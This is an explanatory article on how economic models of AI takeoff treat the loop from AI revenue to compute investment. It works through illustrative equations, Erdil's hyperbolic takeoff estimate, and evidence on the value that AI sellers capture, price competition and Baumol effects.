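# Endogenous investment feedback in economic models of AI takeoff

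## The loop from AI revenue to more computing power

Economic models of AI takeoff are sets of equations that describe how AI and the world economy might change together as machines take over more of the work people do. Economists and AI researchers use them to estimate how quickly AI could go from doing a modest share of that work to doing all of it. Many of these models include a revenue-to-compute loop, in which AI brings in revenue, some of that revenue buys more computing power, and the extra computing power makes AI more capable, so it brings in more revenue.

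OpenAI describes its own business as this kind of loop. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reports that the company's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She argues that even more computing power would have brought in customers faster. The figures fit the loop, but they don't show whether computing power drove revenue or the reverse. A company that expects more customers will order capacity before they arrive, which would produce much the same pattern.

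AI can also improve itself without any sales, because AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which make AI systems more capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this the core feedback loop. They treat the loops that run through the economy separately and expect the larger ones to be slower. Output in their model can represent the production of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI firm, and they think the economic loop is clearly already operating at the scale of the firm.

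All of these models forecast what would happen if their assumptions held. Epoch AI, a research group that built one of them, tells users to rely on its model for the general shape of events and to treat the numbers as much less certain.

### Once around the loop

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Researchers count it in FLOP, basic arithmetic operations such as multiplication. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) for a large, already completed training run.

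An AI company splits its compute among training new systems, running them to answer customers' requests (called "inference"), and doing experiments that help researchers decide what to try in the next training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the models track effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. At least for that purpose, one FLOP in 2026 was equivalent to 700 in 2019.

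With more effective compute, AI performs more tasks. The models usually treat the economy as a long list of tasks. More training increases the number of tasks AI can do, while more capacity to run AI increases the number of "digital workers" available for each task. Output then rises because AI adds to what people already produce and because people can move to tasks AI doesn't perform.

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson put it at about $100 trillion, with roughly half paying for human labor. If AI took over 20% of that labor, the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

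So far, time savings on individual tasks have not translated reliably into economic output. Studies of single tasks often find that AI saves 20 to 50% of the time they take, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Most estimates of the gain in economy-wide productivity growth, however, are below 1% over a long horizon. BIS attributes the difference to firms' difficulty adopting AI at scale and integrating it into production.

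Sellers of AI receive only part of the value it creates. If a $20 subscription saves an office worker ten hours in a month, nearly all the benefit goes to the worker or the employer. The capture share is the fraction of the value that sellers receive as revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is likely to be small. Even so, customers pay almost $10 billion a month to use Claude and GPT models, the main products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is around one-thousandth of the world economy.

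Companies then spend part of the revenue on more compute, and that part is the reinvestment share. Much of this spending is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. In AI, these assets are chips, data centers and power equipment. The cost of building a data center is a capital expenditure, but its electricity bill is not.

Often one company earns the AI revenue and another buys the chips. Friar says that OpenAI prefers partnering to owning, so another firm may buy the chips and charge OpenAI for their use. The capital expenditure then appears in the partner's accounts and the AI revenue in OpenAI's, so tracing the loop in the data requires both sets of accounts.

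Some capital expenditure only offsets depreciation, the loss of an asset's value as it wears out or falls behind newer equipment. A server that costs $50,000 and lasts five years loses an average of $10,000 of value a year, so the owner of a hundred such servers has to spend about $1 million a year to maintain the stock of compute. Only spending above that amount adds compute, which can then generate more revenue to invest.

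### Growth rates and takeoff speed

The models mostly use instantaneous growth rates, which compound continuously. At an instantaneous rate of 40%, a quantity is multiplied by e to the power 0.4 in a year, so $100 becomes $149, compared with $140 under annual compounding. This convention is practical because when several quantities are multiplied together, their instantaneous growth rates add.

Davidson uses this to show where money enters AI progress:

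effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 25% and spending at 20%, all continuously compounded. Effective compute, the product of the three, then grows at 75% a year, so it slightly more than doubles annually. AI revenue most directly increases spending, but it also funds research on chips and algorithms, which raises FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency after a delay.

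Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from limited to full automation. Davidson measures it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A task counts once automating it would be profitable and feasible within about a year, even if no one has automated it yet. If AI reached the 20% mark in 2030 and the 100% mark in 2033, takeoff would last three years.

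The faster effective compute grows, the shorter the takeoff. Davidson's best guess is that training the fully capable AI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI that can do 20% of tasks. At a steady 75% a year, that increase takes a little over 12 years. If investors raised the growth of spending from 20% to 70% and nothing else changed, total growth would be 125% a year and the same increase would take a little over 7 years. Growth isn't steady in the models, because AI speeds up research, but the example shows roughly how much the assumption about spending can matter.

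### Fixed budgets and budgets that respond

One of the two basic ways to model investment is to treat it as exogenous, which means that the modeler fixes its path in advance and AI revenue doesn't change it. Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, takes this approach. According to Davidson, it has spending on the largest training run grow at only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion.

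Endogenous investment depends on other quantities inside the model. For example, a model might set next year's compute budget at 30% of this year's AI revenue, so that the budget changes whenever revenue does. Without an endogenous link, extra revenue can't increase compute, so the model has no revenue-to-compute loop. Cunningham and colleagues hold compute constant in the simpler versions of their model to isolate the effect of better algorithms, then let higher output pay for more compute in a later version. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes a loop in which higher output finances further research.

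### Money already earned and money still expected

An endogenous budget can respond to realized returns, which past AI investment has already earned, or to expected returns, which investors believe AI investment will earn. If a data center cost $1 billion and earned its owner $80 million in profit last year, its realized return was 8%. If investors think a better model will raise yearly profit to $250 million, their expected return is 25%, and they may well pay for a second data center that an 8% return would not have justified.

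Businesses that use AI show a similar gap between experience and belief. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives still expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

If a company buys compute only with its current revenue, the loop can grow only as fast as that revenue allows. Investment based on expected revenue lets the loop grow faster, but also lets it collapse. Suppose a company has $10 billion of AI revenue and spends half of it on compute. Without outside money, it buys $5 billion of compute this year, however promising its next model looks, and can buy $10 billion only after its revenue doubles. If investors expect its revenue to reach $40 billion and advance it another $15 billion, it buys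 $20 billion of compute at once and may have the better model years earlier. But if revenue stays at $10 billion and the investors stop, its purchases fall back to $5 billion, or lower if it has lenders to repay.

The leading AI developers are closer to the second case. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 and revenue of $4.5 billion, so sales could have covered less than half of them. Cunningham and colleagues take the same view of AI labs in general, that outside investment pays for most of their spending.

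The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, are a less clear case because they have had large profits from older businesses to draw on. When one of them spends cloud or advertising profits on AI chips, it is using money it has already earned, but the decision still depends on the return it expects from AI. Even those profits now look insufficient. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) argued in January that the expected scale of investment would force firms to shift from operating cash flow to debt. In June, Fortune (2026) reported BIS's finding that the five largest hyperscalers were on pace to spend more than $1 trillion on AI capital expenditure over 2025 and 2026, and that this spending was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow.

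Some reliance on expectations is hard to avoid because infrastructure takes so long to arrange. Friar writes that securing compute requires commitments years in advance, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) makes the same point. Even a company that wanted to spend only in line with its revenue would have to guess what that revenue will be when the data center opens. OpenAI says it limits the risk by committing capital in stages as evidence of demand comes in. If it sticks to that, its investment rule is mixed, because it plans from expectations but uses realized results to decide how much of the plan to carry out.

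Expectations of future revenue can sustain the loop for a while, but probably not forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged (2026)* notes that frontier compute has grown exponentially and will keep doing so only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. If it doesn't, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies might cut their investment sharply. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and further gains in capability would have to come more from algorithms. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) recalls that canals, railroads and the internet also drew in capital years before the payoff was clear, and BIS observes that those booms ended in reversals of investment and in recessions.

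### Three rules for investment

The main models use three different rules to decide how much investors spend.

- **Growth rates that jump at a threshold.** In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, investment grows at its earlier pace until AI could readily automate a certain share of tasks, 6% in his best guess, and then switches to faster growth rates that he sets in advance.
- **A planner who optimizes over the future.** In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses the path of investment that gives people the highest value of consumption over time.
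- **Spending in proportion to revenue.** A fixed fraction of revenue, or of total output, goes into compute each year, which is in effect what Cunningham and colleagues assume when a 1% rise in output raises yearly additions to compute by 1%.

The proportional rule is the closest to a loop that runs on earnings, because spending moves only when revenue or output has moved. GATE's planner sits at the opposite end and invests entirely on what is to come. Since the planner's forecasts are always right in the basic version, though, investment can run far ahead of current output without ever turning out to be a mistake. (An optional addition to GATE replaces this certainty with beliefs that investors revise as they learn.)

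The threshold rule is harder to classify because its trigger is what AI can do, rather than past profits or an explicit forecast of future profits. Davidson says in a footnote that the faster spending could come from companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside money. He says he models neither in detail.

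## How strong the loop is: a small model with numbers

A single equation is enough to show when AI revenue can keep the loop going and when it needs help from outside. The numbers here are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates. Let X be the dollar value of compute capital, meaning the chips, data centers and power equipment behind an AI industry. Each dollar of capital brings in v dollars of revenue a year, so revenue is R = vX. The industry spends a share s of its revenue on compute, and its capital loses value at a yearly rate d. So

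yearly change in X = svX − dX

and X grows at the rate sv − d.

Suppose v = 0.6, s = 0.8 and d = 0.3. A million dollars of compute then earns $600,000 a year, of which $480,000 goes into new compute, while the existing compute loses $300,000 in value. The stock grows at 18% a year and doubles in a little under four years.

The loop strength, sv, is the extra yearly investment, paid for from revenue, that one added dollar of compute capital generates. Here it is 0.48. In this simple version, the stock grows without outside money only if loop strength exceeds d. If competition halved v to 0.3, loop strength would drop to 0.24 and the stock would shrink by 6% a year, even though the industry still reinvested 80% of its revenue.

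Faster growth needs outside money. To double X every year, the industry has to invest $0.99 a year per dollar of capital, with $0.69 for growth (an instantaneous rate of 69%) and $0.30 to replace what wears out. Revenue supplies $0.48 of that, so outside investors have to supply the other $0.51, or 52% of the total.

The gap was much larger for Anthropic's recent building program. The company announced plans to invest $50 billion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. If Anthropic had reinvested 80% of its revenue at that level, it would have needed about seven years to pay for the investment.

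### Rough real values for v, s and d

OpenAI's figures give a rough value for v. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, so the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for 2025 represent about $72 billion of capital. Annualized revenue of $20 billion makes v about 0.28, less than half the illustrative value. (OpenAI's older chips probably cost less than new ones, which would raise v somewhat.)

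The nearest public figure for s comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its $16.286 billion revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). This isn't quite a reinvestment share, because some of the money pays for electricity and other running costs.

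The illustrative d of 0.3 implies an average life of a little over three years. That is near the short end of the range in Epoch AI's cost model, which Epoch varies from three to seven years for servers and networking gear. Going from three years to seven lowers the estimated yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center from about $13 billion to $7 billion.

Combining v = 0.28 with s = 0.55 gives a loop strength of about 0.15. That is half of a 30% depreciation rate and only about enough to maintain equipment that lasts seven years. The two values come from different companies and dates, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that revenue alone could not have produced the growth in compute up to 2025.

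### Three growth regimes

So far, revenue has risen in exact proportion to capital. To relax that, let

R = v × X^E

and measure X as a multiple of its starting level, so that X = 1 at the start. The exponent E is an elasticity: 1% more compute capital raises revenue by about E%. Doubling the capital multiplies revenue by 1.62 if E is 0.7, by 2 if E is 1, and by 2.30 if E is 1.2. With the same v, s and d as before, all three cases start out growing at 18% a year, but they soon separate.

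| Years from start | X if E = 0.7 | X if E = 1 | X if E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 34,000 |
| Long run | levels off at about 4.8 | grows at 18% a year | diverges after about 16 years |

When E differs from 1, loop strength changes as the stock grows. It equals s times the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital, or s × v × E × X^(E − 1). With E = 0.7, loop strength starts at 0.34 and falls as X rises. Once X passes about 1.5, the reinvestment from an added dollar no longer covers that dollar's depreciation. The stock keeps growing because earlier dollars still generate more reinvestment than they lose to depreciation, but it grows by less each year and levels off at about 4.8, where total reinvestment equals total depreciation.

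With E = 1.2, each dollar of capital earns more as the stock grows, so the growth rate rises. By year 15 the stock is doubling every ten weeks, and after about 16 years the equation reaches a singularity, a point where its value is infinite. Few people who build these models think anything will become infinite. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they usually expect the equation to stop describing the world before then.

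Another of Ord's reasons for doubt is that growth can reach a singularity only if the feedback loop's generation time, the time it takes to go around once, shrinks rapidly toward zero. Each trip around the revenue-to-compute loop includes raising money, building a data center, training a model and finding customers for it. Ten-week doublings would require all of that to happen far faster than it does now.

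An E above 1 doesn't guarantee growth, because increasing returns make the loop unstable in both directions. If v were 0.3 at the start, the stock would begin to shrink, and the decline would speed up because a smaller stock earns less per dollar.

Cunningham and colleagues find the same threshold of 1 in their larger model. They measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, so their "strength" corresponds to E, not to the dollar measure sv. Suppose 1% more compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, by some measure, and 1% more capability brings in 1.6% more revenue. The product is 0.8, so this loop alone would die out. But they add the contributions of several loops, including the one in which AI improves its own algorithms. A revenue loop with a strength of 0.8 can therefore be part of an accelerating system if the other loops contribute more than 0.2 in total.

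*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses nearly the same equation. Capital grows with a power of itself and shrinks through depreciation, but the model also subtracts operating and compliance costs that rise as AI becomes more capable. Those costs would weaken the loop as the technology improved.

### What pushes E up or down

More capable AI pushes E up because customers will pay more for the same amount of computing. If doubling the compute also led to a model that earned 15% more per unit of capacity, E would be about 1.2. New uses also raise E by bringing in customers who had no reason to buy before.

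Saturating demand lowers E. The customers with the most valuable uses tend to buy first, so sellers have to cut prices to reach the rest. If selling twice as much AI requires a price cut of 19%, revenue rises by only 62%, so E is about 0.7. Competition between AI companies has a similar effect.

Revenue can still rise when AI gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are falling steeply but usage is rising even faster, so total spending keeps going up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If the price halves and usage triples, customers spend 50% more.

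Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold and its revenue tenfold over two years. If compute alone explained the revenue growth, E would be about 1.02. But revenue also grew because algorithms improved and many people tried a chatbot for the first time, so the true E could well be lower. The estimate also uses capacity in gigawatts as a stand-in for capital in dollars.

Revenue has also come in bursts, which makes E hard to measure over a short period. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes GPT-3 as a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took OpenAI to $1 billion of annualized revenue in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents set off another burst late in 2025, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the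 first eight months of 2026.

You and Bye think the future of this growth depends partly on whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. If it does, E can stay high through many doublings of compute. If AI adoption as a whole is a single wave, E will fall as the wave passes, and measurements of E from its steepest part will look far too high. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* considers the case where the revenue from scaling has an upper limit, and calls for more work on how revenue responds to compute investment.

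### Effective compute grows faster than capital

X is measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more effective compute every year. When X grows at 18%, effective compute grows at 73%, given the rates used earlier for cheaper chips (25%) and better algorithms (30%).

Measured algorithmic progress is faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of about threefold a year for pretraining (the long first stage of training, mostly on text) and 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. At threefold a year, effective compute would nearly quadruple annually even if X stopped growing, as long as owners kept replacing old chips with better ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so it might slow if X leveled off.

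This matters for the regime with E = 0.7, because better technology can raise v even when capital stays the same. If v rose by 10% a year, X would not level off but would grow at a long-run rate of 10% divided by 1 − E, or about 33% a year. The ceiling of 4.8 therefore applies only if revenue per dollar doesn't improve over time. If price competition passed the whole improvement on to customers, v would not rise and the ceiling would still apply.

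### An early estimate from data

Early equations for AI takeoff mostly left out money. *Modelling Continuous Progress* describes two of them, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which machine intelligence speeds up its own improvement without any spending. In *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), a LessWrong forum post, Ege Erdil tried to estimate a feedback loop from figures on AI revenue and investment.

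Let f be the resources that people devote to improving AI, as a fraction of current GWP, and let x be the output that AI generates, in the same units. As long as AI can't replace human effort, Erdil assumes

dx/dt = r × f^(1 + B)

where dx/dt is the yearly increase in AI output, r sets the speed and B sets how strongly growth accelerates. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which here means AI that can substitute for human effort, its own output joins the investment:

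dx/dt = r × (x + f)^(1 + B)

Any B above zero leads to a singularity. If x includes all the resources devoted to AI, the singularity arrives after x(0)^(−B) / (B × r) years, where x(0) is the starting value of x.

For B, Erdil borrows a value of about 0.5 from the researcher David Roodman, who fitted a similar equation to the history of GWP. For r he needs AI revenue, its growth and the investment behind it. The consulting firm Gartner had put AI software revenue at $51 billion in 2021, and other sources put yearly AI investment at around $75 billion. He rounds these to revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of $100 billion in 2021. With GWP at $100 trillion, an investment of 0.001 raised AI output by 0.0001 in a year:

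0.0001 = r × 0.001^1.5

So r is about 3. Roodman's fit to human history is equivalent to about 0.05, which makes AI roughly 60 times faster.

Erdil then supposes that AGI arrives immediately and the world devotes all of GWP to improving it. The starting value is 1, and the singularity comes after 1 / (0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. GWP would double in about the first 70 days. He calls this starting value "fishy" because rising input prices would probably limit the share to 10 to 20% of GWP, though he expects GWP growth before AGI to offset some of this. When he puts probability distributions on all the inputs, the middle half of his results runs from one month to one year, with a median of three months. With a different forecast of when AGI will arrive, the median becomes one year.

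Erdil's equation makes the loop stronger than the small model does, because it has no depreciation and puts all of AI's output after AGI back into improving AI. It also extrapolates far beyond his data, in which a dollar of AI investment raised yearly revenue by 10 cents. When investment is a thousand times larger, each dollar raises yearly output by about $3 in the equation. That whole increase comes from B, which is taken from centuries of human history and may not apply to AI.

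Small changes in B have large effects. If B is 0.4 and r is refitted to the same data, the eight months become 19. If B is 0.6, they become about three. Erdil uses 0.5 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but he draws r separately, so his distributions don't include this link between B and r.

Erdil also sketches a gradual transition, in which the exponent on AI's own contribution rises as AI takes over more of the research. Runaway growth begins when that exponent passes 1, the same threshold as for E. In his simulations, growth in the year before the singularity is typically 30 to 70%, so there would be some warning. He had too little data to estimate how quickly the exponent rises, which he suggests may be the most interesting question.

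### The dispute over training costs

Erdil had also argued that AI models earned somewhat less than they cost to create. He relied on an estimate by Cotra that the total cost of developing a large model is 10 to 100 times the cost of its final training run, which put GPT-3 at $100 million to $1 billion. A commenter objected that this was far too high, recalling that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a figure of around $20 million. The commenter thought a multiplier of two or three made more sense, because OpenAI had trained many tiny models to predict how a large one would behave, then trained the large one once. On that view, AI models already earned much more than they cost.

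Erdil replied that he had asked many people about the estimates and none had told him they were off. He thought the main cost was researchers' time, and $20 million would pay 100 people at $200 an hour for about 120 days each, which seemed too little to him. He said a factor of three wouldn't change much in this context. He conceded that his revenue and investment figures covered AI very broadly and didn't represent frontier research. He would have preferred a list of every large model with its cost and revenue, but no such list existed.

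The disputed training costs don't enter the calculation of r directly, because Erdil used $100 billion as the figure for all AI investment. But if the true figure were a third of that, with the same revenue growth, r would be about five times higher and the eight months would shrink to six or seven weeks.

The result also depends on whether the figures cover one company or the whole field. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022, a tiny part of the $60 billion that Erdil used. If that growth had taken $1 billion of investment, the top of his range for GPT-3, the same formula would give a singularity in two weeks. Because B is above zero, larger fields have an advantage of scale in the equation, so fitting it to a small part of the field makes each dollar of investment look much more effective. In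 his reply to the commenter, Erdil says he thinks such growth laws work better with total investment in an area, since even a small developer benefits from everyone else's work.

### What newer figures do to the inputs

Frontier AI is now large enough for its figures to replace the broad 2021 ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. Their combined annualized revenue has grown by about $120 billion since the start of the year, a pace of roughly $130 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects hyperscaler capital expenditure of $770 billion for 2026. Some of that spending has little to do with these two companies' revenue, and Axios notes that part of it pays for future capacity and for maintaining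 existing systems, so the table also shows the result with half the amount. B stays at 0.5 and GWP at $100 trillion.

| Inputs | Yearly revenue gain | Yearly investment | Fitted r | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2021–22 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 3 | 8 months |
| 2026, all hyperscaler spending | $130 billion | $770 billion | 1.9 | 12 months |
| 2026, half of that spending | $130 billion | $385 billion | 5.4 | 4 months |

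The inputs have grown enormously while the answer has barely moved, but this seems to support Erdil's estimate only if B is held fixed. With data from two periods, B can be estimated by fitting the equation to both at once instead of being taken from the history of GWP. Using all hyperscaler spending gives a B of about 0.26 and more than six years to a singularity, while using half gives a B of about 0.9 and about eight days. Neither result is a forecast, because the data for the two periods don't measure quite the same thing. The results show that the available data can't determine B, which affects Erdil's eight-month estimate more than anything else does.

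Erdil's views have also changed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation startup Mechanize, put AGI in 2045 or later and reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. They still expect explosive economic growth once AGI arrives, with the economy doubling every year, but this is far slower than the 70-day doubling in Erdil's 2022 calculation.

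## How much of AI's output becomes revenue for investors

In the small model, each dollar of compute capital earned v dollars of revenue a year. That figure depends on how much value the compute creates and on the capture share, the fraction of the value that sellers receive:

v = capture share × yearly value created per dollar of compute capital

Value here means everyone's total yearly gain from AI, before subtracting the cost of supplying it. Models that set compute investment as a fraction of total output leave out the capture share, because they treat users' gains as money that chip buyers can spend.

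Suppose AI adds $1 trillion of value a year and runs on $667 billion of compute capital, so each dollar of capital creates $1.50 of value a year. As before, sellers reinvest 80% of revenue and capital depreciates by 30% a year.

| Capture share | Revenue | Reinvested in compute | Depreciation | Change in compute capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion | −$120 billion (−18%) |
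| 25% | $250 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion | none |
| 40% | $400 billion | $320 billion | $200 billion | +$120 billion (+18%) |

AI is equally useful in all three rows. When 40% of its output becomes revenue for investors, that revenue is enough to fund the stock's growth without outside money. At 10%, outside investors have to add $120 billion a year just to keep the stock from shrinking.

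If investors capture a constant share of the value AI produces, the size of that share affects v but not the elasticity E. If the share falls as AI spreads, E falls too. For example, if value is proportional to compute capital to the power 1.2 and the share captured is proportional to compute capital to the power −0.3, revenue is proportional to compute capital to the power 0.9, and a feedback loop that would have accelerated levels off.

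Davidson sets the growth rates of investment in advance, and he acknowledges that leaving out firms' profit incentives is a significant weakness of his report. He says takeoff could be slower if labs can't capture the value they create and so can't raise money for training runs that cost much more than, say, $5 billion. In the earlier example, where effective compute grew at 75% a year, freezing spending would cut that growth to 55% and increase the time needed for a 10,000-fold increase from about 12 years to almost 17.

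The labs' fundraising has not been limited to that level. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. But investors provided that money based on what they expect Anthropic to earn, so the amount raised is weak evidence of how much value the company captures now.

### What consumers gain and what they pay

The most direct evidence on the capture share comes from surveys of American chatbot users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 12 months and about 115 million adult users, the March 2026 figure gives a consumer surplus (the value people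 get beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

The study compares this with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. Adding that revenue to the 2025 surplus gives a total value of about $130 billion, so the capture share is 11%. The share for the United States alone would be lower, since much of the revenue comes from elsewhere. But the revenue figure is based on a July 2025 Gartner forecast and may be too low. OpenAI alone ended that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion, including sales to businesses.

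Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion and US revenue at roughly $7 billion, for a capture share of about 7%. Both results are above the historical norm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

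The survey answers are hypothetical, and a minority of users account for much of the total. In March 2026, half of users said they would give up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents would not do so even for $500. A flat $20 subscription therefore loses many light users and collects very little of what AI is worth to the heaviest ones. More recent growth in the surplus has come from new users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates that the surplus was $183 billion in July 2026, although the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March.

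### Businesses adopt slowly

Sellers can charge business customers by usage, so they may capture more of the value AI creates for those customers. It is hard to tell whether they do, because many firms are paying for AI before they see any gain. If a company spends $1 million on AI and its output hasn't changed, the seller has captured more than 100% of the value so far. That can't last, because the customer will eventually cancel if it doesn't see results.

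Firms use AI more as they connect it to their systems and redesign work around it, and AI companies increasingly pay for part of that effort. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who build AI systems alongside customers. Use can then grow quickly. Firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026, although subscription revenue doesn't necessarily rise in proportion.

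Slow adoption weakens the investment feedback loop even when customers eventually pay, because the equipment loses value in the meantime. At a depreciation rate of 30%, a data center with no customers for its first two years loses about 45% of its value before it earns anything.

### Falling prices and competition

Labs usually charge businesses per token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. It cautions that the fastest drops were recent and might not continue.

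Suppose a customer pays $10 for AI to do a job worth $50 to them, so the capture share is 20%. If the price falls 40-fold, to 25 cents, the capture share falls to 0.5%. Revenue is unchanged if customers then buy 40 times as many jobs, each still worth $50, and falls if they buy fewer than that. If the additional jobs are worth less than $50, the capture share recovers a little, but revenue does not rise.

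Labs partly avoid falling prices by selling better models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models, so customers who want the best model don't get the full benefit of falling prices. A lab can charge a premium while its model is ahead, but has to cut the price as rivals catch up.

Rivals may be catching up faster. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest labs all cut prices within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, on which OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July while the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%. If doubling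 compute capital also raised revenue by about 15%, E would be about 0.2. This estimate relies on one month of data from one platform, but it is far below the 1.02 that OpenAI's own figures for 2023 to 2025 suggested.

Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained models, so any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running them. In July 2026 Vercel reported that open-weight models had reached 29% of the volume on its platform. Some customers switch readily between companies offering the same open model, and consumers don't seem strongly attached to one product either. Respondents to the March survey used 2.6 AI products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users valued ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

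Peterson gives reasons to think this pressure has limits. Running an open model well still takes expensive infrastructure and expertise, and developers may stop releasing their models once they get close to the frontier.

### Automated tasks lose value

The Baumol effect would limit revenue even for a seller with no competitors. When tasks depend on each other, making one abundant lowers its price and raises the price of whatever is still scarce. In Davidson's example, if AI increased the number of therapists 100-fold, the price of a session would fall, so the therapy industry would not become 100 times as valuable.

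GATE's formula for combining tasks shows how large the effect can be. This example ignores capital and uses GATE's default setting for how easily tasks substitute for one another. If AI multiplies the work done on a third of all tasks by ten while people stay in their existing jobs, total output rises by 59%. But the automated tasks' share of income falls from 33% to 10%, so customers pay about half as much in total for ten times as much of that work. Pay for the remaining tasks more than doubles.

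If AI sellers received the full market price for everything their systems did, they would earn about a quarter of the added output. Most of the gain would go to people whose jobs AI couldn't do. These shares depend on the substitution setting and would change if workers moved to the scarcer tasks, as GATE assumes by default.

### Chip makers, cloud companies and labs

Several companies share the money that customers pay. Peterson reports that in 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. In early 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. If the 16% fee and the 55% share both applied to a $100 marketplace sale, $16 would go to the marketplace and $55 to suppliers of compute and infrastructure, leaving $29 for staff and everything else.

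*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a 2026 paper, predicts that AI labs will keep the lasting profit. It argues that competition drives down the return on hardware because anyone can rent similar chips, while labs can charge a markup for trained models and trusted brands, which are hard to copy. This is plausible when chips are plentiful, but chip owners can charge more when chips are scarce. Cheap open-weight models also weaken the case that labs can sustain their markup.

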